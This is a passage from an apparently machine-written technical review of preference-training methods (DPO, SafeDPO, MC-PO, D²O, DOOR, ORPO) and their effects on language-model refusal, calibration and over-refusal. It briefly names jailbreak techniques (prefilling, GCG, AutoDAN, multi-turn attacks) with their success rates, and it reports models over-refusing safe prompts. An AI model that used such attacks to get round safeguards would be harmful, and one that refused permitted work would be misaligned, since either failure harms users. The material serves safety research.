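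Rejected responses from a cautious model can make the policy refuse less often, even when the chosen source refuses more often than the rejected one. The trained refusal rate equals the reference rate times the chosen-to-rejected ratio for refusals, divided by the average ratio over the reference model's responses. Suppose the rejected source refuses 70% of the time, evades 29% and complies 1%. The ratio is 1.14 for refusals but 5 for compliance, because harmful answers are rare among the chosen responses and even rarer among the rejected ones. The average ratio is 1.73, so the refusal rate falls to 33%.

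With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the refusal rate is 99% for the third source in the table and below 0.01% for the fourth, which has 92% compliance.

### Pairs from a model that already refuses

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two cautious models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on pairs of their own responses. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model fine-tuned by Xie and colleagues labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, PairRM, a general reward model, determined which was preferred. Razin and colleagues trained each model on 85% of its pairs and kept the rest for testing.

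This training aimed to make the models refuse, without trying to keep them helpful. But on the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the test prompts. After training, the models gave harmful answers to some prompts they had refused twice before. SORRY-Bench counts gibberish as a refusal, so the falls were not caused by the models breaking down in this way.

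For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. PairRM's rankings don't explain the drop in refusals, because choosing the winner at random when both responses were of the same type led to a similar drop. The log-probability of the chosen refusals also fell, as in the single-token experiments with "No" and "Never".

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Filtering by CHES score.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which are those least likely to cause displacement. If they used the whole benchmark, this left about 19 pairs per model. Refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that refusal rates fell again.
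- **Adding a likelihood term.** An SFT term on the chosen responses prevented the fall, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
- **Using different responses.** SORRY-Bench comes with "gold" responses from a varied set of base and safety-trained models, labelled by people. DPO on these raised the log-probability of chosen responses and did not reduce refusals.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher on CHES than pairs with one of each, so filtering by CHES score mostly removed same-type pairs. The judge's labels already identify those pairs. Selecting pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal might therefore work as well as CHES, without the extra computation.

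### What the density ratio explains

The formula with p+/p− predicts the opposite of what happened. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, and a judge always prefers refusals to answers. The chosen response is a refusal unless both responses are answers, so 96% of chosen responses are refusals. The rejected response is a refusal only if both are, so 64% of rejected responses are refusals. Treating the chosen and rejected responses as independent gives a p+/p− of 1.5 for refusals and 0.11 for answers, which would raise the odds of refusing from 4 to 1 to 54 to 1. The two responses in a pair are not independent, but accounting for this only strengthens the prediction. The odds become infinite, and the ideal policy always refuses.

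Both predictions require comparisons between refusals and answers, but the dataset contained few. If 74.4% of the Llama responses were refusals and at least 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, at most 8.8% of the pairs could have contained a refusal and an answer. On every other prompt, the data determine ratios only within one type of response, so the loss can reach its minimum at any refusal rate, as in the earlier A/B/C example.

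Missing comparisons allow the refusal rate to fall, but it fell rather than rose because of the path gradient descent took. Two refusals often have similar hidden states, which makes displacement likely.

The drop in refusals is harder to explain for pairs of two non-refusals. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and both groups caused displacement and lowered refusal rates. Probability lost by two harmful answers could have gone to refusals and raised the refusal rate. A model that answers a prompt both times also probably has little refusal probability to lose on that prompt, so the drop presumably happened mostly on other prompts, through shared parameters. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory makes it hard to say in general which kinds of response will gain probability, so finding out whether refusals or harmful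 answers gain it requires an experiment.

DPO on safety data does not usually backfire like this. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports that training on 2,000 samples reduced the success rate of attacks by 10% to 30%, at a cost of about $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The SORRY-Bench result is best treated as evidence of a risk in one common method, in which both responses come from a model that already refuses most harmful prompts. The same problem can grow over repeated rounds of preference training, because each successful round leaves fewer harmful answers to use as rejected responses.

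### Compliance–refusal data

In compliance–refusal data, every pair contains a refusal and an answer. The refusal is the chosen response if the prompt is harmful and the rejected one if it is harmless. In ordinary preference data, a harmless prompt typically has two answers, one better than the other. Haldar and colleagues found that compliance–refusal data led to safer models than ordinary preference data did, and to a stronger separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the models' internal representations.

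The difference depends on which probability ratios the data determine. Suppose raters prefer a good answer to a poor one by 4 to 1 on a harmless prompt, and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. At β = 1, a policy that gives them 80% and 20% fits this comparison perfectly, and so does one that refuses 99% of the time and gives them 0.8% and 0.2%. Training on harmful prompts makes refusals more likely, and this can spread to harmless prompts because comparing the two answers does not prevent it. If the data also contain pairs in which an answer beats a refusal on harmless prompts, the second policy has a higher loss than the first.

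To fit both kinds of prompt, the model must tell them apart. Let h be the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and consider two possible first words of the response, "Sorry" and "Sure". The log-odds between them are

(W_Sorry − W_Sure) · h

where W is the output embedding of each word. The log-odds must be positive on harmful prompts and negative on harmless ones, so the hidden states must end up on opposite sides of a plane. Haldar and colleagues argue more generally that alignment training makes a model implicitly classify prompts by safety, and that more contrastive data improves this classification.

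The follow-up paper, *f-GRPO and Beyond*, describes how to measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers take the last-layer hidden state of each prompt's final token and use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these states vary most. They then calculate the Bhattacharyya distance between the harmful and harmless clusters, which grows as the clusters move apart or become tighter. For two bell curves with the same spread and centres d standard deviations apart, the distance is d²/8.

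Haldar and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between this distance and safety. Models whose clusters were farther apart had lower attack success and higher robustness scores. Every alignment method they tested separated the two clusters more than the base model did, though to different degrees.

This correlation doesn't show that separation causes robustness. Training on more or better safety data could produce both, and the way separation is measured makes some correlation almost inevitable. The model computes its first word directly from the last-layer hidden state, so a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones must separate them there. The comparison of datasets is stronger causal evidence because the researchers chose the data, but it supports only the claim that compliance–refusal data improve both separation and safety.

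Beyond a certain point, greater distance is also a weak indicator of how well a model classifies prompts. If both clusters follow bell curves of equal width, a boundary halfway between them misclassifies 2.3% of prompts at a distance of 2 and 0.003% at a distance of 8. Attackers also don't use the plain prompts that define the clusters, and a disguised request could fall among the harmless prompts even if the clusters are far apart. A better test of causation would be to push the clusters apart while holding refusals on plain prompts fixed, then check whether attacks succeed less often.

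The source of the responses also affects how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separated them less after on-policy f-GRPO than after training on fixed preference pairs, either alone or combined with on-policy f-GRPO. All three methods improved separation over the base model. One possible reason for the difference is that fixed compliance–refusal pairs include both a compliant response and a refusal for every prompt, while the policy's own samples for a prompt may all be compliant or all be refusals.

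### Hard negatives

Much of contrastive learning favours hard negatives, which here are rejected responses that are difficult for the model to distinguish from the chosen one. MC-PO justifies this preference statistically. The maximum likelihood gradient has one term that raises the score of the chosen response and another that lowers the scores of responses in proportion to their probability under the current probability model. A rejected response that the model already scores poorly contributes little to the second term, so using it as the only sample gives a poor estimate of that term.

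MC-PO therefore draws the rejected response from several candidates, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(u), where u is its current implicit reward. Four candidates with implicit rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −4 would be chosen with probabilities of 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. The choice also affects the size of the DPO step, which is proportional to the weight σ(u(y−) − u(y+)). If the chosen response has an implicit reward of 1, the weight is 0.27 for a rejected response at 0 and 0.007 for one at −4, about 40 times smaller. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so MC-PO chooses each candidate with equal probability. It starts to favour hard negatives only as the policy moves away from the reference model.

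Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with GPT-4's. The first two models in the table trained on responses from various language models, and the last trained on its own responses.

| Starting model | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 25.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 66.9% |

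DPO's results for the Mistral model had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, so this gain is uncertain. Always using the candidate with the lowest implicit reward as the rejected response gave poor and variable results, as the theory predicts. Using the one with the highest implicit reward did as well as sampling when the candidates were good.

Rejected responses can also be too hard. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues made an extra candidate for each prompt by swapping two tokens in the chosen response. When DPO always used this near-copy as the rejected response, the Llama model's win rate fell to 1.1%, a collapse that the displacement theory predicts for pairs that share almost all their tokens. When the near-copy was only one of several candidates, DPO with random selection reached 23.6% and MC-PO reached 29.0%, down from 33.7% and 35.8% without the near-copies. Chen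 and colleagues describe MC-PO as robust to such noise despite this drop.

These benchmarks test general instruction following, and the same selection rule could work badly for refusals. For example, a harmful prompt might have four candidate rejected responses, three refusals and one harmful answer. If the refusals have implicit rewards of 1 after some training and the harmful answer has −2, MC-PO would choose the harmful answer 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% under random selection. Almost every pair would then contain two refusals, the type of pair that lowered refusal rates on SORRY-Bench. The maximum likelihood argument for this choice is that the policy has already moved away from the harmful answer, but it assumes that the update changes only what it is meant to change. Displacement arises from the update's side effects on other responses.

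### Training on negatives alone

The chosen response in a safety dataset is only the safer of two and may still be harmful. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found only a small difference in harmlessness between chosen and rejected responses in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, and considerable toxicity among the chosen ones. They propose discarding the chosen responses and learning only from those people labelled as bad.

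Simply removing the chosen response from the DPO loss leaves

log( 1 + [π(y− | x)/π_ref(y− | x)]^β )

This loss only pushes probabilities down, and Duan and colleagues warn that it leads to catastrophic unlearning, in which the model loses its general abilities. Their method, D²O (distributional dispreference optimisation), uses the model's own responses as an anchor. For each bad response y−, it samples K responses y₁ to y_K and minimises

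−log σ( (β/K) Σ log [π(y_i | x)/π_r−(y_i | x)] − α log [π(y− | x)/π_r+(y− | x)] )

The reference model π_r− is a more harmful model, such as the original one, and π_r+ is a more helpful one, such as the policy from the previous pass. The samples come from the policy at different stages of training. Some sampling prompts include moral instructions, which reduce the risk of using harmful responses as anchors. Averaging over K samples also limits the effect of any harmful response among them.

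With K = 1, α = β and a single reference model that also supplies the samples, D²O reduces to DPO with p+ = π_ref. In the refuse/evade/comply example, if 20% of the rejected responses refuse, 30% evade and 50% comply, and β = 1, the ideal policy refuses 77% of the time. DPO with the safer chosen source reached 92%, so most of the increase from the initial 50% requires no chosen data. Averaging over very many samples reduces noise but also changes the optimum. In the same example, setting the derivative of the averaged loss to zero gives a refusal rate of about 91%.

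Duan and colleagues trained the Alpaca model on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human labels. They report that D²O produced less harmful and more informative responses than ten baselines, including DPO, and that training was more stable. The method depends heavily on what people label as bad. If people labelled unhelpful refusals as bad, so that the negatives were 90% refusals, 8% evasions and 2% answers, the K = 1 version would lower the refusal rate in the example from 50% to 8%.

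A model also can't learn a refusal from self-generated anchors if it never produces that refusal. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) addresses this with DOOR, a method that directly raises the likelihood of refusals, including those that follow the beginning of an unsafe response, and uses a separate loss on negatives alone to lower the likelihood of harmful content. Unlike DPO, DOOR rewards a higher refusal probability even when the gap between the two responses is already wide.

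### Reordering pairs by safety

Raters often find a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal, so ordinary helpfulness labels can teach a model to comply. SafeDPO, a method from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, corrects these pairs using a label that says whether each response is safe:

1. If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
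3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

The method comes from an RLHF objective that forbids unsafe responses, which is equivalent to giving them a reward of minus infinity. Safe responses keep their helpfulness rewards. If the reference model gives a safe response nonzero probability on every prompt, the optimal policy is the usual one, proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), restricted to safe responses. A safe response always has a higher reward than an unsafe one, so swapping makes the labels consistent with the objective.

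SafeDPO also subtracts a margin Δ from the implicit reward gap in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. This doesn't change the ideal optimum, where the gap is infinite, but it keeps the training signal strong for longer. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the signal falls to half its maximum only once the log-ratio between the two responses has moved by 100 nats. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

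The main experiments start from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and use about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. One baseline, DPO-SafeBetter, trains only on pairs whose preferred response is safe, so it discards the pairs that SafeDPO would swap. The table gives the share of responses to the dataset's test prompts that a separate model judged harmless, and results on XSTest, judged by GPT-5.1. SafeDPO uses a margin of 10, and the other methods use none.

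| Method | Harmless on test prompts | Harmless on unsafe XSTest prompts | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 50.5% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 100% | 12.4% |

The large gap between DPO-SafeBetter and SafeDPO shows that the swapped pairs are valuable. In these pairs, a rater preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, so they supply the comparison that determines whether the model complies. DPO-SafeBetter filters them out, which removes the comparison along with the wrong label. This also leaves it with less data, which may account for part of the gap.

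SafeDPO's advantage over DPO trained on harmlessness labels comes partly from its margin. When Kim and colleagues added the same margin to the DPO baseline, its share of harmless responses rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, about three points below SafeDPO. SafeDPO was still more helpful by the model-based measure, scoring 4.9 against 3.4 on a scale where the SFT model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels scores 10.

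Discarding pairs of two unsafe responses also fits the SORRY-Bench findings, where pairs of two non-refusals lowered refusal rates. Other recipes keep such pairs. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for instance, builds pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF by choosing the response that annotators considered safer, which can still be unsafe. SafeDPO does keep pairs of two safe responses, and many of these responses may be refusals on harmful prompts. This seems to do little damage when the data also contain many pairs of one safe and one unsafe response.

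The safety gains came with more refusals of safe prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute the 12.4% over-refusal rate to the strict ban on unsafe responses, but that ban does not cover harmless answers to safe prompts, so it would not lead the ideal policy to avoid them. A likelier cause is that the training data contain too few pairs in which an answer is preferred to a refusal on a harmless prompt that sounds harmful. Compliance–refusal data include such pairs by design.

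In a separate evaluation, five people labelled responses to 100 test questions, judging helpfulness without regard to safety. They rated 94% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 50% helpful, compared with 43% and 87% for the SFT model. GPT-4, by contrast, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, perhaps because it scored safer responses as more helpful.

### Similar or distinct pairs

A rejected response can be both a hard negative, as the statistical argument recommends, and distinct from the preferred response, as the displacement argument recommends, because the two criteria use different measures of closeness. In MC-PO, a rejected response is hard if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. The CHES score measures how similar the hidden states of two responses are. A fluent harmful answer that is still more likely under the policy than under the reference model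 is a hard negative, but it is very different from a refusal. Such answers are the best rejected responses for teaching a model to refuse, because they provide a strong training signal and pairing them with refusals directly contrasts refusing with complying.

Harmful answers are also scarce in samples from a model that already refuses. If a model complies with a prompt 2% of the time, two samples contain one refusal and one answer only 3.9% of the time, and sixteen samples contain at least one of each about 28% of the time. Developers can take the missing answers from other models, as in SORRY-Bench's gold data, but answers the policy would almost never write provide a weaker signal and can worsen the squeezing effect. A selection rule such as MC-PO's can still help if it chooses only among harmful answers.

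Hard negatives of the same type as the chosen response can help improve responses within that type, for example by making refusals less preachy or answers more accurate. On most harmless prompts, moving probability from one good answer to another does no harm, which may be why MC-PO works well on general benchmarks. On harmful prompts, the total probability of refusing matters more than which refusal the model gives. Developers who want better-worded refusals should therefore also include pairs in which the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, and measure the refusal rate as well as the loss during training.

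## Refusal calibration on unfamiliar prompts

Refusal calibration is how closely a model's probability of refusing matches the share of cases in which refusal is the right response. In a fully calibrated model, refusal is right for 60% of the prompts that the model refuses 60% of the time, and the same match holds at every other rate. Some prompts have no single right response. Careful reviewers would disagree about whether to say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, for example, because the question could come from a worried parent or from someone planning harm. For such a prompt, the share of reviewers who would refuse can serve as the benchmark.

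### Calibration and error rates

Most safety studies report a harm rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, and some also report over-refusal. Neither number measures calibration. Suppose four hypothetical models take a test in which half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless.

| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
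| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | No, because only half of its refusals are right |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Hesitates | 80% | 20% | No, because every prompt it refuses 80% of the time is harmful |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The coin-flipping model is calibrated but useless, while the hesitant model sorts the prompts perfectly without being calibrated. If both error rates are low, calibration on the same prompts must be good too, because the average calibration error can't exceed the average error rate. A low harm rate alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes six models fine-tuned only on refusals, separately for each of five categories of harm. They refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones.

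It is debatable whether a model should act on calibrated probabilities. If a model refuses a disputed prompt 60% of the time, a user who submits it five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. Developers may therefore prefer a firm decision for each prompt. Calibration still helps them choose the probability of harm at which the model refuses, which can be lower when the possible damage is more severe.

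### What β does to calibration

A model trained with DPO may not be calibrated even on its training prompts. Suppose each prompt has one refusal and one answer, and the data record how many raters preferred each. The model's optimal odds of refusing are the raters' odds of preferring the refusal, raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds of refusing.

| Raters who prefer refusal | Reference refusal rate | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
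|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 60% | 20% | 21% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

When the reference model is equally likely to refuse or comply, the policy matches the raters at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the policy almost always refuses if 60% of raters prefer refusal and almost never refuses if 40% do. If the reference model favors either response, the policy does not match the raters even at β = 1. For a policy with β = 0.1 to match a 60% preference for refusal, the reference model would have to refuse about 2.5% of the time, and a prompt that divided the raters differently would need a different reference rate.

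The implicit rewards, however, are calibrated at every β. In the first row, the refusal's implicit reward exceeds the answer's by log 1.5, and σ(log 1.5) is 60%, the rate at which raters prefer the refusal. DPO learns the raters' preferences accurately, but the resulting policy exaggerates or understates them. RLHF has the same optimum, so the KL-regularised objective causes this, not DPO's shortcut. Supervised fine-tuning on each rater's preferred response would give a policy that refuses 60% of the time, whatever the reference model.

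Since real datasets usually contain one judgment per pair, calibration in practice depends on generalisation between similar prompts with different labels.

### From ratios on one prompt to refusals on another

There is an argument that contrastive losses leave this generalisation poorly controlled. It runs as follows:

1. A paired loss fixes ratios between responses to the same prompt, up to a term C(x) that cancels.
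2. No term in the loss compares a response to one prompt with a response to another.
3. The probability of refusing a new prompt therefore depends on the features that it shares with the training prompts.
4. The responses that the data set against each other influence which features the model learns.

If all four are true, a model could fit its training pairs perfectly and still refuse the wrong unfamiliar prompts.

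Cancelling C(x) does little harm by itself, because the ratios between responses to the same prompt still determine how often the model refuses that prompt, as long as the comparisons link refusals to answers.

Other methods besides DPO also lack comparisons between prompts. Supervised fine-tuning sums a separate term for each prompt, and the reward model in RLHF has its own arbitrary C(x). Unpaired losses do respond to differences between prompts, but they depend on how often each prompt occurs in the two pools, not on how harmful it is.

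The objection is stronger for compliance–refusal data. Let d(x) be the implicit reward of the refusal minus that of the answer. Harmful prompts contribute −log σ(d(x)) to the DPO loss, and harmless ones contribute −log σ(−d(x)). This is the loss of a logistic classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, with d(x) as the log-odds that a prompt is harmful. Each term involves only one prompt, but the same parameters produce d(x) for every prompt. On new prompts from the same source, σ(d(x)) can therefore be as well calibrated as any other logistic classifier. The policy's odds of refusing are the reference model's odds times exp(d(x)/β), so a small β still makes them too extreme.

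The third premise is true of every learned model, since they all rely on shared features when they meet a new input. Refusals depend on which features the model uses. Suppose d(x) is a weighted sum of two features, the presence of an alarming word and harmful intent, each coded as +1 or −1. If every harmful training prompt has both and every harmless one has neither, training that starts with both weights at zero keeps them equal. A harmless question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program then has d(x) = 0, and the policy refuses it as often as the reference model does. Including harmless prompts with alarming words in the training data would force the weight on intent above the weight on the word and make d(x) negative for this question.

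In this example, the choice of prompts determines which features the model learns, and supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts would leave the same ambiguity. The choice of rejected responses can also matter. If the data contain only harmful prompts, with short refusals chosen over long answers, the loss can fall because the model learns to favour short responses everywhere. Adding harmless prompts where the long answer is chosen prevents this. The argument is therefore strongest for datasets that compare refusals with answers rarely, or on only one kind of prompt.

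### What pretraining and supervised refusals contribute

Before preference training, language models have been trained on a lot of text about harm, and supervised fine-tuning has usually taught them to refuse, so they don't start with two equally weighted features. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces how refusal develops across released checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo. It measures the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and tests whether removing it stops the model from refusing. The base model rarely refused. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction, and later checkpoints kept a very similar one. Removing the direction suppressed more refusals after DPO than before it, but the stages also differed in data and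 optimisation, so the comparison can't isolate DPO's effect.

Pretraining can also affect how much refusal a model loses later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and further pretrained each on a different 500 million tokens of text. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. After fine-tuning, their scores on refusal, instruction following and general ability were within about one point of each other. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 32.2 points in the copy further pretrained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy further pretrained on harmful scenarios with safety critiques.

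UltraFeedback rewards general helpfulness, so the fall in refusals was a side effect on prompts unlike those in the preference data, as expected from the within-prompt argument. But reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, without preference pairs, also lowered refusal rates, by 16.9 and 6.1 points, so a contrastive loss is not necessary for refusals to fall. The retained refusals were also poorly targeted, since the copy trained on safety text refused more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench too. The protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same amount of text to a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so it may be negligible in fully pretrained models.

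The same kind of training can push different models in opposite directions. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusal rates for five models in Arabic after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. The table shows two of them.

| Model | Benign prompts, SFT → DPO | Harmful prompts, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |

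For Qwen, the log-odds of refusing fell by about 0.36 on both benign and harmful prompts, so DPO made the model less likely to refuse without making it better at telling the prompts apart. For Llama, the log-odds rose by 0.5 on benign prompts and 0.7 on harmful ones, which is mostly a general shift towards refusing. DPO can also help models refuse the right prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning reduced false refusals to 11% while the models still refused every harmful prompt. However, the wording of the refusals got worse, and 94% to 95% of them were rated as low quality.

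### Good training metrics without refusals

Training on a preference loss can also appear complete before the model has begun to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports such a case in a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model. One DPO run on the first-generation model, with β = 0.1, paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. By the end, the implicit rewards ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.

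Both can be true because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model. The chosen refusals had an average implicit reward of 0.85, so at β = 0.1 their log-probability had risen by an average of 8.5 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 4,900 in probability. An increase of that size would raise a refusal's probability from one in a billion to about five in a million, and the model would still almost never produce it. The rejected answers had become only about six times less likely, and the model could give other harmful answers in their place.

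The model's freely generated responses didn't change on its training prompts either, so this was not mainly a failure to generalise. The run lasted only 153 steps, and with 16 test prompts the true refusal rate could have been as high as about 20%. But two other DPO attempts also failed, including one on the second-generation model with about 28,400 pairs from other sources. Menezes and colleagues conclude that developers should check what a model generates and never rely on the reward margin.

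Supervised training on refusals worked much better. The second-generation model refused roughly 1% to 3% of harmful prompts before this training. Afterwards, it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The supervised data also included helpful answers to sensitive questions and general instructions, because a supervised loss, like a contrastive one, needs the right mix of prompts to avoid over-refusal. In a smaller test with 34 harmless prompts, the model refused 32.4% of them when general data made up 10% of the mix. It refused 5.9% at 50% and 11.8% at 60%, a difference of only two refusals.

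### Comparing losses under shift

DOOR raises the likelihood of refusals directly and uses a separate loss to suppress harmful content. One of two criticisms of DPO in the analysis behind DOOR is that DPO stops teaching refusals too early. At β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the weight on DPO's gradient falls to 0.7% once the log-ratio between refusal and harmful answer has widened by 10 nats, even if the refusal is still unlikely. DOOR keeps full weight on the refusal, which could have helped in the Portuguese run.

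The other criticism is that DPO generalises poorly, because a training step that favours the refusal over the harmful answer may also raise the logits of responses outside the data. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* calls these responses "out-of-distribution", but in the derivation they are other responses to the same training prompt. The derivation therefore describes likelihood displacement and doesn't show how the model will behave on a new prompt.

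The experiments do include new prompts. The training data for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B combined general instructions with refusals and harmful answers to prompts from SORRY-Bench and another safety benchmark. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for text that gets past a model's refusals. The tests of these two methods used prompts from HarmBench, a separate benchmark. The table gives the results for Llama, with attack success in the first four columns.

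| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Refusals of benign XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |

DPO did much worse than SFT against prefilling, but the two were almost equal against the attacks on HarmBench prompts. The SFT baseline had trained on refusals that follow the beginning of a harmful answer, which closely resembles a prefilling attack. Adding such examples to DPO made it more robust, so the difference in training data accounts for part of the gap. On ordinary prompts, DPO's clearest disadvantage was over-refusal, which rose by almost five points. DOOR did better than both on every attack, though it changes both the loss on refusals and the loss on harmful answers.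 Multi-turn attacks still succeeded about half the time. Over-refusal tended to fall with longer training, so robustness and over-refusal didn't simply trade off against each other.

DPO performs well in another comparison. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on instructions without safety data. They then trained it on a mixture of general and safety preferences, separately with DPO, KTO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. ORPO adds a contrast between the two responses to the supervised loss and uses no reference model. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the models wrongly answered, first on prompts from the training source and then on two unfamiliar datasets,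 with responses sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

These results are evidence against the idea that a paired contrast by itself harms generalisation. KTO scores responses singly and ORPO raises the likelihood of chosen responses directly, yet both did worse than DPO on unfamiliar prompts. PPO, which also learns from pairs through its reward model, generalised about as well as DPO. DPO's false refusal rate never exceeded 2.2%, so it wasn't refusing everything, but the test sets didn't include XSTest or other borderline prompts. PPO and ORPO also used higher learning rates than DPO and KTO. DPO had the lowest harm rate on familiar prompts too, so it may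 simply have moved further from the starting model than KTO or ORPO did.

ORPO ranks very differently in other studies. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares six ways of fine-tuning models for specialised domains and finds that ORPO left them least vulnerable to attack, and SFT and DPO most vulnerable. In that study, ORPO's pairs contrasted safe with unsafe responses, while SFT had no explicit safety signal, so ORPO's advantage may come from the information in its pairs.

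ORPO also did well in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which compares SFT, SFT with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO on three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 35% to 48% of the time after SFT and 3% to 22% after ORPO. On safe XSTest prompts, the models refused 36% to 62% of the time after SFT and 32% to 34% after ORPO. Both error rates were lower after ORPO than after SFT in all three models, but the ORPO models still refused far too many safe prompts.

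The study also found that every training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training therefore changed the internal features that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with written reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions (1 for identical directions) fell from 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late ones.

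This partly supports the premise that the contrast influences which features a model learns. ORPO's contrast seems to have a smaller effect than the reasoning text, which is a change in the training data. The datasets also differed, since SFT used 16,000 benign and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts matched to the safety dataset. The comparison did not include DPO. Nguyen and colleagues also found that one unchanged model switched from refusal to compliance on 7% of harmless test prompts between two runs.

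### Changing the data and keeping the loss

Experiments that keep the DPO loss fixed show how much other training choices matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order of the training pairs and the reference model. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training had been removed, and built a dataset in which every chosen response was safe and every rejected one unsafe.

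They ranked the pairs by difficulty by comparing the starting model's own response with the chosen and rejected ones. A pair counts as easy if the model's response is already closer in meaning to the safe one. Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the ranked pairs into three stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the current policy becomes the new reference model. Other versions used only some of these steps. The table averages the harmful response rates over three unfamiliar benchmarks and the three models.

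| Training recipe | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 84.9% |
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages with new reference models, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Gradually growing pool of pairs, fixed reference model | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% |

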